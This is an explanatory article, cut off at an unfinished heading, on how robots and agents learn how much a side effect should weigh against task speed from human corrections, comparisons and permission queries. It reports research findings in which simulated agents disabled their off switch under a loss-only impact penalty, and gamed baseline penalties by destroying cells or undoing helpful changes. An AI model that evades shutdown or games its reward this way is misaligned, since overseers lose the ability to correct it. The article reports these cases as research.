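# Learning from Corrections How Much Side Effects Should Count Against a Task

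## What does it mean to weigh side effects against a task?

An agent that carries out a task also changes things unrelated to it. For example, a delivery robot may scuff a door frame, or a self-driving car may splash people on the pavement. When the user minds these side effects and avoiding them makes the work slower or worse, the agent has to trade speed or quality against side effects. Users disagree about how much speed or quality to give up to avoid a given side effect. Researchers in robotics and machine learning treat this trade-off rate as a number that an agent can estimate from people's reactions, such as pushing the robot aside, stopping it, rewriting its plan, or saying which of two plans they prefer.

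*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because nothing else in the room affects its reward. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could damage many other things in the room. The paper also discusses a general penalty for changing the environment, but the designer would still have to decide how large to make it relative to the reward for the task.

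A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task and that the user may mind. As Amodei and colleagues point out, nobody has a reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. There are plenty of cases among products already on sale. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Once the agent knows about a side effect, it can sometimes avoid it without doing the task any less well. In other cases it has to give something up. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car must either slow down or splash someone. How far the agent should depart from its fastest plan then depends on what the user will tolerate, and the agent needs the user's feedback to learn this.

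### A box, a rug and three routes

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study a robot that must push a box to its destination as quickly as possible, but crossing a rug on the way makes the rug dirty. They remark that a user might accept some dirt if going around the rug took ten times as long. Suppose the robot has three routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and leaves 4 stains. Route B takes 14 minutes and leaves 1 stain. Route C goes around the rug, takes 20 minutes and leaves none.

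Minutes and stains are *features*, meaning measured quantities of a behaviour. Suppose further that the user's overall cost for a route is

cost = minutes + λ × stains.

The *side-effect weight* λ is the number of units of task reward that one unit of side effect cancels. Task reward is measured in minutes here, so λ is in minutes per stain. A user with λ = 3 would wait up to three extra minutes to avoid one stain on the rug.

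Route A has a total of 10 + 4λ, B has 14 + λ, and C has 20, and the route with the lowest total is best. A's total is lower than B's when 10 + 4λ < 14 + λ, which means λ < 4/3. B's is lower than C's when 14 + λ < 20, which means λ < 6. So A is best for λ below 4/3, B for λ between 4/3 and 6, and C for λ above 6.

| Route | Minutes | Stains | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 3 | Cost if λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
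| A | 10 | 4 | **14** | 22 | 42 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 15 | **17** | 22 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

To act well, the robot only needs to know which interval λ falls in. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 switches the robot from route A to route B, but doubling it again to 4 does not change the route. If the robot guesses the wrong interval, the user gets a worse route. For a user with λ = 3, route A has a cost of 22 and route B has a cost of 17. If the robot takes route A, the difference of 5 minutes is the *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen behaviour is for the user than the best available one.

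Leaving stains out of the reward is the same as setting λ to zero, which is the mistake in the vase example. With any finite λ, however large, a big enough saving in time will always justify another stain. That trade-off is reasonable for rugs but would be a poor way to treat injuries, and Saisubramanian and colleagues confine their work to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

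### Rewards as lists

The example is modeled on *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation it may meet. Each route above stands for a policy. If chance affects the results, the minutes and stains are averages over many runs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action a single number. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* gives each action a list of numbers, one per objective, so route A gets (−10, −4) for losing ten minutes and making four stains. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that keeping the list allows a more useful explanation of an agent's choices. If a robot smashes a vase, a single number can show only that swerving would have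 lowered its score by some amount. With a list, the user can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and can then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

To choose, the agent must still reduce the list to one number. A user's *utility function* is the rule for doing this. It is *linear* if it is a weighted sum, as in the rug example, where utility is the negative of the cost. A user who barely minds the first stain but is furious about the fourth has a nonlinear utility function, which no single λ can express.

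An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Routes A, B and C all qualify, but a route that takes 15 minutes and leaves 2 stains would not, because B is faster and leaves fewer stains.

When a task has several side effects, each has its own weight, so λ generalizes to a *weight vector* w with one number for each objective. Hayes and colleagues scale these numbers to add up to 1, so λ = 3 becomes a weight of 0.25 on minutes and 0.75 on stains. This scaling doesn't change which route scores best, because that depends only on the ratio between the weights.

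Some researchers express tolerance without an exchange rate. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the agent a *slack* δ, the most task reward it may give up to reduce side effects, and the agent reduces them as far as δ allows. With a slack of 4 minutes, the robot takes route B, and it would refuse C even if C saved a hundred stains. The researchers use slack partly because minutes and cleaning bills come in different units. That is a fair difficulty, but λ converts between the units, and the user's behaviour contains evidence about λ.

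### What the user's reactions reveal

A *correction* is feedback in which the user changes what the agent did or planned, by pushing, editing, stopping or instructing it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too far above the table, so the person sitting there pushes the arm down. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, and the arm returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence about the weights in the person's reward function, which the person knows and the robot does not.

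In the rug example, the robot sets off on route A and the user pushes it onto B. If the user acts in their own interest, B must cost them less than A, so 14 + λ < 10 + 4λ, and λ exceeds 4/3. The same step works for any number of features. When the features are costs, as minutes and stains are, the weighted sum of their differences (chosen behaviour minus rejected behaviour) cannot be above zero. For the switch from A to B, that sum is 4 − 3λ. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces comparisons, corrections and emergency stops to inequalities of this kind, assuming that the user never errs. It treats a stop as a preference for the halted behaviour over letting the robot continue.

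Doing nothing is also informative. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that because a person can either switch a robot off or leave it running, leaving it running is also a choice. Suppose the robot takes route B and the user doesn't intervene, though they could have sent it by route C. That suggests 14 + λ < 20, or λ < 6.

A user's silence is only suggestive, because the user may have been out of the room or may not have thought the matter worth getting up for. Losey and colleagues include the person's effort as a separate penalty in the reward, which makes silence weaker evidence and a correction stronger evidence. For example, if redirecting the robot is as much of a nuisance as a two-minute delay, a user will let B pass at any λ up to 8, and will correct A to B only if λ is above 2.

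In a *comparison*, the user says which of two behaviours is better. The agent can choose the pair, including pairs that would never arise from corrections. Route A is better than route C when λ is below 2.5, so asking about those two splits the range in which B is best, even though the robot would take neither. Further comparisons among the three routes can't narrow λ any more, because users with λ = 3 and λ = 5 rank them identically, and even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't distinguish the two values. A weight is *identifiable* if unlimited feedback of a given kind would determine it, so λ is only *partly identifiable* here.

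### Allowing for inconsistent choices

Real users slip, hurry and change their minds, so an agent that turned every push into a strict inequality would soon hold contradictory ones. The usual remedy is a *noisy-choice model*, in which people favour the better option more reliably the more there is at stake. For two options with utilities U(A) and U(B),

P(user prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(B) − U(A)))).

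β is the user's *choice consistency*. At β = 0 the user picks either option with equal probability, and when β is large the user almost always picks the better one. For routes A and B the utility difference is 3λ − 4, which is 5 minutes for a user with λ = 3. This user picks B 62% of the time if β is 0.1, 92% if β is 0.5, and 99% if β is 1.

For a user with λ = 1, A is the better route by one minute, but with β at 0.5 this user still chooses B 38% of the time. A correction from A to B therefore makes higher values of λ more plausible, but no longer proves that λ exceeds 4/3.

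With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(β × utility). The user with λ = 3 and β = 0.5, choosing among all three routes, would pick A about 6% of the time, B 77% and C 17%. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the one that assumes the least about a person who on average comes within a fixed distance of the best option.

This is still an assumption, and it has critics. It implies that mistakes become extremely rare when the stakes are large, but people also misread questions and press the wrong button. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a variant in which the person answers at random one time in ten, whatever the stakes. They also report that researchers who judged text summaries for one project agreed with each other in only about 73% of cases. Some of that disagreement is noise,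 but some must be real difference of opinion, which a model will miss if it attributes all the disagreement to a low β.

### Whose weight it is

The value of λ depends on the user and the setting, so the task of moving a box does not determine it. The same person may have different weights for a doormat and an heirloom carpet, or a lower weight when a removal van is waiting outside. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore make the penalty for a side effect depend on a user-specific tolerance parameter. Losey and colleagues go further and allow a person's objective to change from day to day.

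Survey evidence points the same way. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people recruited online about the side effects of a household robot, such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and of a self-driving car. They analysed 180 valid responses for each. About 77% would tolerate the household robot's side effects. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs, so at least three in ten would accept the bumpy ride but not the hard braking. On a tolerance scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car, but a third of the household group and a quarter of the driving group gave a score below 3.

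The survey recorded stated attitudes to imagined machines, and a tolerance score of 3 cannot be converted into minutes per stain. Its question about money came closest to giving an exchange rate. Roughly three quarters of the household group were willing to lay down a protective sheet, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer did not supply one. Just under half of the group would therefore pay, so a single λ for everybody would be wrong for many of them.

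## Why not set the weight by hand or ask permission each time?

A designer could avoid learning λ by choosing a value before the agent starts work, and could avoid listing side effects by penalizing change in general. The agent would then receive

reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline.

The baseline is a state of the world chosen for comparison, and the deviation measures how far the actual state is from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain the idea with a vase and an omelette in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent can avoid breaking a vase by taking slightly longer to walk around it, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would therefore rule out the omelette. With a suitable weight λ, a penalty can outweigh the few seconds gained by breaking the vase but not the large reward for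 the omelette.

### Measuring change in general

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and some agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. Another baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In a second simulation, agents with this baseline collected a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but it fails when the agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing there would crash the car and spill a passenger's coffee anyway, so the agent gets no added penalty for spilling it.

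Krakovna and colleagues propose a deviation measure called *relative reachability*, which measures lost options. In its simplest form, a state has a reachability of 1 if the agent can get to it and 0 if it can't. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all possible states, compared with the baseline. Suppose the only permanent changes an agent can make are to break some of ten vases. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the deviation to 0.75, and breaking a third raises it to 0.875.

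*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures deviation using goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the deviation is the average change in how much reward the agent could still collect under each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that, in small simulations, preserving the agent's ability to pursue many random goals often preserves its ability to pursue the right one. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for changes in either direction left it alone.

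Neither measure is in minutes, so λ also has to convert units, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. If the designer wants breaking the first of the ten vases to count for five minutes, λ must be 10. The second vase then counts for only 2.5 minutes and the third for 1.25, which is wrong for a user who minds each breakage equally. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give a version of attainable utility preservation that divides the total change by what the agent could attain by doing nothing. This cancels the units of the auxiliary goals, but the designer must still decide how many minutes a 10% change is worth.

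A general measure can also miss what the user cares about. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of its waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another a lot of harmless oxygen, so the penalty favours the toxic reaction. Changing λ can't correct this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of a toxic release.

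### Lowering λ until the agent acts

In a simulation, the designer can search for a good value. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment. They kept the one that scored best on a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represented the designer's true preferences. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who could write such a function for a real household could give it to the agent directly.

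Without that function, the obvious procedure is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the task gets done. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, object that the range of useful values may be very narrow. Suppose, for example, that doing nothing has zero reward and zero deviation, a careful plan earns 10 with a deviation of 2, and a destructive plan earns 24 with a deviation of 5. The careful plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 5, and beats the destructive plan when 10 − 2λ > 24 − 5λ, which means λ > 14/3, or about 4.67. A designer who starts at 10 and goes down in steps of 2 will see an idle agent at 10, 8 and 6, and a destructive one at 4.

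Lindner and colleagues add that other common tuning methods can make the same jump. Smaller steps would help in this example, and in a simulator the designer can go back and try the values in between. Outside a simulator, the designer finds out that λ was too low only after the damage is done.

Sometimes there is no useful range. If the destructive plan earned 26, the agent would switch directly from inaction to destruction at λ = 5.2. Armstrong and Levinstein expect this problem with powerful AI systems, because people would report and discuss anything such a system did, and the reaction could affect economic policy or later AI development. Any useful action would then have a large impact. The argument is much weaker for a robot pushing a box, because few people will hear about its work.

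### Penalty sizes in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measured the effect of several penalty sizes. SafeLife is a collection of grid levels in which cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for removing red cells or for building patterns in marked squares. Green patterns are fragile and don't affect its reward. Some levels have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

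The researchers penalized the agent by λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, not counting the agent's cell and its goals. They trained agents with different values of λ and ran each one ten times on each of 100 test levels. The table shows average results for removing red cells, as fractions of the maximum possible.

| λ | Task done, no spawners | Green damage, no spawners | Task done, with spawners | Green damage, with spawners | Yellow damage, with spawners |
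|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | **0.91** |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, a λ of 1 reduced green damage by about 30% and the agent still did most of the task, although it took 153 steps per level instead of 69. With spawners, a λ of 0.5 made the agent less safe. Yellow damage rose from 0.09, about the score for patterns the agent never touches, to 0.91. Each new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent had a reason to destroy it. At a λ of 1.5 the damage fell again, but the agent did almost none of its task.

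The choice of baseline caused much of this, and Wainwright and Eckersley had not expected a starting-state penalty to work well in changing environments. Even so, λ transferred poorly between tasks. They considered a λ of 1 a good compromise for levels without spawners, but on levels where the agent only had to reach the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing green damage.

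These are early results from small neural networks, and better measures of deviation soon followed. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single random auxiliary goal. Their agents completed the tasks and avoided many side effects. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate agent only to avoid side effects and penalized the main agent for acting differently from it. Their results still depended strongly on the size of the penalty, and agents with few side effects often did very little. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ of attainable utility preservation with one that adjusts during operation.

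### Asking permission

An agent can also avoid choosing λ by asking the user which changes are acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some of these also require moving a box that may hold something fragile. Each feature, such as whether the carpet is clean, is free to change, locked or unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user approves a change.

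Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot may ask about only a fixed number of features, k. It chooses them as follows:

1. It plans as if every unknown change were allowed, and notes which features the best plan alters. It then locks various combinations of these features and plans again, adding any new features that the new plans alter. It stops when no new ones appear. A feature that none of these plans alters is not worth asking about.
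2. For each set of k questions, it calculates the worst-case regret. This is the most the user could lose because the robot asked these questions instead of the best k questions for that user's actual permissions.
3. It asks the set with the lowest worst-case regret, and follows the best plan that changes only what the user has approved.

Suppose a path with no unapproved changes takes a robot 30 minutes. Crossing the carpet takes 10, opening the door takes 20, and opening the door and moving a box takes 14. If the robot can ask only one question, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the user forbids crossing the carpet but would have allowed opening the door and moving the box, so the robot takes 16 minutes longer than the fastest path the user would have allowed. This extra time is called regret. Asking about the door has a worst-case regret of 20 minutes, because the user might forbid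 opening it but would have allowed crossing the carpet. With two questions, the robot should ask about the carpet and the door, which reduces the worst-case regret to 6 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The greedy method usually did as well when the robot could ask very few questions, and the two methods differed little when it could ask about nearly every carpet.

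This method only improves on a safe plan the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts without one and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. The robot needs an estimate of how likely the user is to approve each change. Suppose one path needs permissions 1 and 2 and another needs 1 and 3, with a 50% chance of approval for permission 1 and 60% for each of the others. If the robot pursues the path most likely to be approved and asks first about the permission on it most likely to be granted, it needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about permission 1 first reduces the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both paths.

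To find such questions, the robot looks for features whose approval would bring it closest to a safe plan, or whose refusal would rule out the most plans. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, two versions of this rule needed close to the fewest possible questions. They also needed far less computation than choosing questions optimally, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

### Why permission is not an exchange rate

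Asking permission requires no unit conversion, and people can answer without thinking about weights. If the answers are right and the list of features is complete, the agent won't make a change that the user has forbidden. But a yes removes the penalty for the change, which is the same as setting its λ to zero, and a no rules the change out however much the task suffers without it.

In the rug example, the best choice for a user with λ = 3 is route B, with its single stain, but asking whether the robot may dirty the rug can't lead to it. If the user says yes, the robot takes route A, with a regret of 5 minutes, and if the user says no, it takes route C, with a regret of 3 minutes.

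The robot could ask a more detailed question, such as whether it may leave one stain. Zhang and colleagues discuss such limits in their 2018 paper, but the number of cases to plan for can grow very quickly. A limit also goes out of date when the alternatives change. If route C took 15 minutes instead of 20, the same user would prefer it to B, but permission for one stain would lead the robot to the wrong route.

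A question that states the time saved avoids this problem. The robot could ask whether it may leave three more stains to save four minutes, which is the difference between routes B and A. If the user answers consistently, a yes means λ is below 4/3, and a no means it is above. The robot can then apply that bound to routes it has never asked about, as long as the user minds stains there equally.

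## How does a correction change the weight?

A correction from route A to route B suggests that λ is too low, but the agent still has to decide how far to raise it. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed a rule that a robot arm can apply while it is still moving:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of corrected behaviour − features of original behaviour).

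Features count as rewards here, so route A's features are (−10, −4). A correction that removes stains increases the second number, so the rule raises the weight on stains.

### From a push to a new weight

Losey and colleagues derive the rule in full. The person's score for a behaviour is w · Φ, where w is the hidden weight vector and Φ is the list of feature totals, less the penalty for effort. Ideally the robot would keep a probability for every possible w, revise it after each push, and plan with all later pushes in mind. That takes too long to compute for a moving arm, so the robot keeps only its most probable w and plans the best path for it. It handles a push as follows:

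1. The robot estimates the path that the person intended. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and spreads the bend smoothly along the path, keeping the start and end points in place.
2. It assumes that the intended path probably scores well and takes little effort to reach. The probability of an intended path is proportional to exp(w · Φ(intended) − κ × distance²), where the distance is measured from the planned path and κ is the price of effort. This is the noisy-choice model with β set to 1 and a penalty for effort.
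3. An exact probability would require a sum over every path the person could have intended. The robot approximates that sum from paths close to the planned one, which leaves exp(w · ΔΦ − κ × distance²), where ΔΦ is Φ(intended) − Φ(planned).
4. The robot has a starting guess w₀ and treats weights far from it as less likely, following a bell curve with variance η. The most probable w is then the one that maximizes w · ΔΦ − |w − w₀|² / 2η. The effort penalty does not contain w, so it drops out.
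5. At the maximum the slope is zero, so ΔΦ = (w − w₀) / η, which gives w = w₀ + η × ΔΦ. Every later correction adds another term of the same kind.

The step size η is therefore the variance of the starting guess, so a correction changes the weight more when that guess is less certain.

Because of the approximation in step 3, a correction that the current λ already predicts changes λ as much as the first correction did. Under the full noisy-choice model, it would hardly change λ. If the person makes no correction, λ stays the same, because there is no feature difference to add. Losey and colleagues compared this simplified rule with a much slower method that keeps probabilities, in a simulated task with one unknown weight. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the rule's normalized regret was slightly higher (0.62 versus 0.55).

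### The rule on the three routes

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0, keeps the weight on time fixed at 1, and uses a step size of 0.2. It takes route A, and the user corrects it to route B, which leaves three fewer stains. λ rises by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The robot still chooses A, because B is better only when λ is above 4/3. A second correction raises λ to 1.2, and a third raises it to 1.8, so the robot switches to B.

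If B is the user's best route, the corrections stop and the estimate stays at 1.8, whether the true λ is 1.5, 3 or 5. A user with λ = 8 would go on to correct B to C, but C has only one fewer stain than B, so each correction adds 0.2. This user would need 22 more corrections to change the route.

Learning can resume in a different room. Suppose the robot has to choose there between a 10-minute route with two stains and a 15-minute route with none. With λ at 1.8 it takes the quick route, but a user with λ = 3 prefers the clean one. Each correction now adds 0.4, so after two corrections λ is 2.6 and the robot takes the clean route.

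A larger step size reduces the number of corrections needed but can overshoot. With a step size of 2.5, the first correction from A to B raises λ to 7.5, and the robot jumps to route C. A user with λ = 3 then has to correct the robot back to B, which lowers λ to 5.

The example keeps the weight on time fixed because the rule could otherwise make it negative. Route B takes four minutes longer than A, so a step size of 0.3 would lower the weight on time from 1 to −0.2. The robot would then prefer slower routes even when they had no other advantage.

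### The guarantee from coactive learning

Except for the step size, this is the *preference perceptron*, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* for systems such as search engines. In *coactive learning*, a system presents its best guess, the user returns something better, and the system adds the difference in features between the two to its weights. The user's option need not be the best possible one. For example, if a search engine lists ten pages and the user clicks on the second and fourth, the user would probably have preferred to see those two first.

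Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this interpretation of clicks on data from 16 students who had answered questions with Google. They moved the clicked results to the top, then used relevance judgements from human assessors to score the original and new rankings. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because the clicks had not changed the order. The clicks remained accurate for students whose top ten results the experimenters had reversed.

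The preference perceptron comes with a limit on regret. Suppose every correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap in utility between the system's proposal and the user's best option. Then, over T rounds,

average regret ≤ 2R × |w*| / (α√T).

Here w* is the user's true weight vector, |w*| is its length, and R is the greatest length a list of features can have. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit. If some corrections close less than the fraction α, the limit rises by the average shortfall divided by α. The system does not need to know α.

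The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the step size is 1. It has three steps:

- The system always proposes the option that scores best under its current weights, so the correction cannot score higher under them. This keeps the learned weight vector from growing longer than 2R√T.
- Each correction adds its true gain in utility to w · w*, where w is the learned weight vector. After T rounds, w · w* equals the total gain.
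- The product w · w* cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total gain is at most 2R√T × |w*|. Dividing by αT gives the limit on average regret.

The assumption about α is fairly mild. If a user with λ = 8 corrects route A to B instead of C, the cost falls from 42 to 22. The lowest possible cost is 20, so the correction closes 91% of the gap. But the user also has to make corrections when the gap is small. If the user accepts a slightly worse route because correcting it is a nuisance, that adds to the shortfall.

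The guarantee covers regret, not the accuracy of the weights. If B is the user's best route, a robot that stops updating at λ = 1.8 has no further regret on the three routes, however far 1.8 is from the true value.

### Tighter limits on regret

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, using an example with a new feature in every round. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a much stronger guarantee for a fixed number of features, d, in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. Their method keeps total regret below a limit proportional to d, however many rounds there are. It replaces the single step size with a matrix, so the estimate can move further in some directions than in others.

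*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the limit to a multiple of √d, which is the best possible apart from the constant. Its method may need computation that grows exponentially with d. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) achieves a limit of the same order in polynomial time, and *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) obtains it as a special case of a more general result.

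Sakaue's analysis assumes that the user always returns the best available option, which is hard to do when correcting a robot by pushing its arm. Cai and colleagues also cover users who return anything at least as good as the proposal, but in that case they measure regret against what the user returned. If each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best option, regret against the best option is at most 1/α times regret against the returned option.

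These limits describe the long run. The constant in Sakaue's proof is 2²¹, or about two million, while a single round can add at most 2 on the same scale. Sakaue did not try to make the constant small, but at its current size the guarantee is not useful for a household robot that receives twenty corrections.

### An arm that learns and an arm that yields

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their rule on people, and Losey and colleagues report the study in detail. Ten members of the UC Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds but no experience with this robot, worked with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. Each used two versions of the arm, in an order that the researchers varied. One version updated its weight after every push and replanned the rest of the path. The other yielded to the push like a spring and then returned to its original path.

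The arm began each of the three tasks with a wrong objective. In the first it let the cup tilt, in the second it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop. The arm weighed path length against one other feature, such as closeness to the laptop, so it had only one weight to learn. Participants tried each task twice with each version.

With the learning arm, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the yielding arm. They found the learning arm no more predictable (4.7, compared with 4.9 for the yielding arm). One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

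A yielding arm is a weak baseline because it can't improve, however often people push it. Losey and colleagues also simulated an arm that keeps the bent path after each push but learns no weight. In the laptop task, this arm needed more corrections than the learning arm because each push changed only part of the path. The learning arm followed the desired path unaided after four corrections.

In the study, the experimenters chose the objective, showed participants the desired path, and asked them to produce it with as little pushing as possible. The participants' own preferences played no part. The cost measure covered only the feature that needed correcting, not the length of the path. The study is therefore good evidence that people can convey a preference by pushing, but not that the arm found how much longer a path anyone would accept to make the laptop safer.

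### Keeping track of uncertainty

The basic rule produces one number without indicating how reliable it is. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) replaces that rule with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of the weights and a measure of the uncertainty in each. It replaces the step size with a matrix calculated from that uncertainty and the expected noise.

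The rug example shows the benefit of using a distribution over λ. Suppose the robot gives λ = 0 a probability of 90%, and λ = 3 and λ = 8 a probability of 5% each. It starts on route A, which has the lowest expected cost, and the user corrects it to B. With β at 0.5, the noisy-choice model gives this correction a probability of 12% if λ is 0, 92% if λ is 3, and almost 100% if λ is 8. The probability of λ = 0 falls to 53%, and the rest is split almost equally between the other two values. The expected costs are now 20.6 for A, 16.6 for B and 20 for C, so the robot switches to B after one correction. It still allows for the possibility that the user would prefer C.

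Losey and O'Malley describe a robot arm that carries coffee near a laptop with a table beside it. When the user pushes the arm away from the laptop, it also moves away from the table. A robot with a single estimate learns to avoid both, while one that tracks its uncertainty is confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. While the user is still available, the second robot can choose a starting position that lets it learn more about the table from the next correction. If no more corrections are coming, it can avoid the table as a precaution.

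### Reading several corrections together

The basic rule treats each correction as separate evidence, which can mislead when a person can't fix everything at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves that arm towards the correct side but squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests the person doesn't care about the bag.

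Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of corrections instead. For each candidate weight vector, they add up the rewards of the paths that resulted from the corrections, counting earlier paths less, and subtract the person's total effort. They then compare this score with the best that any sequence of the same number of corrections could have achieved under those weights. The robot computes these best scores before the task so that it can still learn while performing it.

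Nine participants made five attempts each, and the robot had to identify the right weight vector from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it read the corrections as a sequence, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it read the corrections separately, which is no better than guessing. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, so the extra computation helps mainly when corrections interfere with one another. The experimenters again assigned the preferences, and choosing among three candidates is much easier than estimating λ on a continuous scale.

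### Using only the direction

A push has a direction and a size, and people find the size harder to get right. Suppose a user wants a cup carried 10 cm above the table and dislikes errors in either direction equally. If the cup is at 12 cm, a downward push of less than 4 cm brings it closer to the right height, but a push of 5 cm leaves it further away. The range of useful pushes shrinks as the robot gets closer to the desired behaviour.

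*Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses only the direction of a correction, such as "lower" or "go left". Each correction rules out the weights under which a move in that direction would not have helped, and the robot picks its next estimate from those that remain. In the rug example, suppose the robot knows that λ is between 0 and 10, starts at the midpoint, 5, and takes route B. A user with λ = 8 signals that they want fewer stains, which only route C offers, so λ must be above 6. The robot moves its estimate to 8, the midpoint of the remaining range, and takes route C after one correction, whereas the basic rule needed 25.

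Jin and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the weights that the corrections imply, which a limit on regret doesn't guarantee. In two games with human players, their method succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than earlier methods. But one mistaken correction can permanently rule out the true weights, whereas under the basic rule, later corrections can reverse an error. They address this by averaging several corrections before each update, so people need to be right only on average.

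### Demonstrations and comparisons

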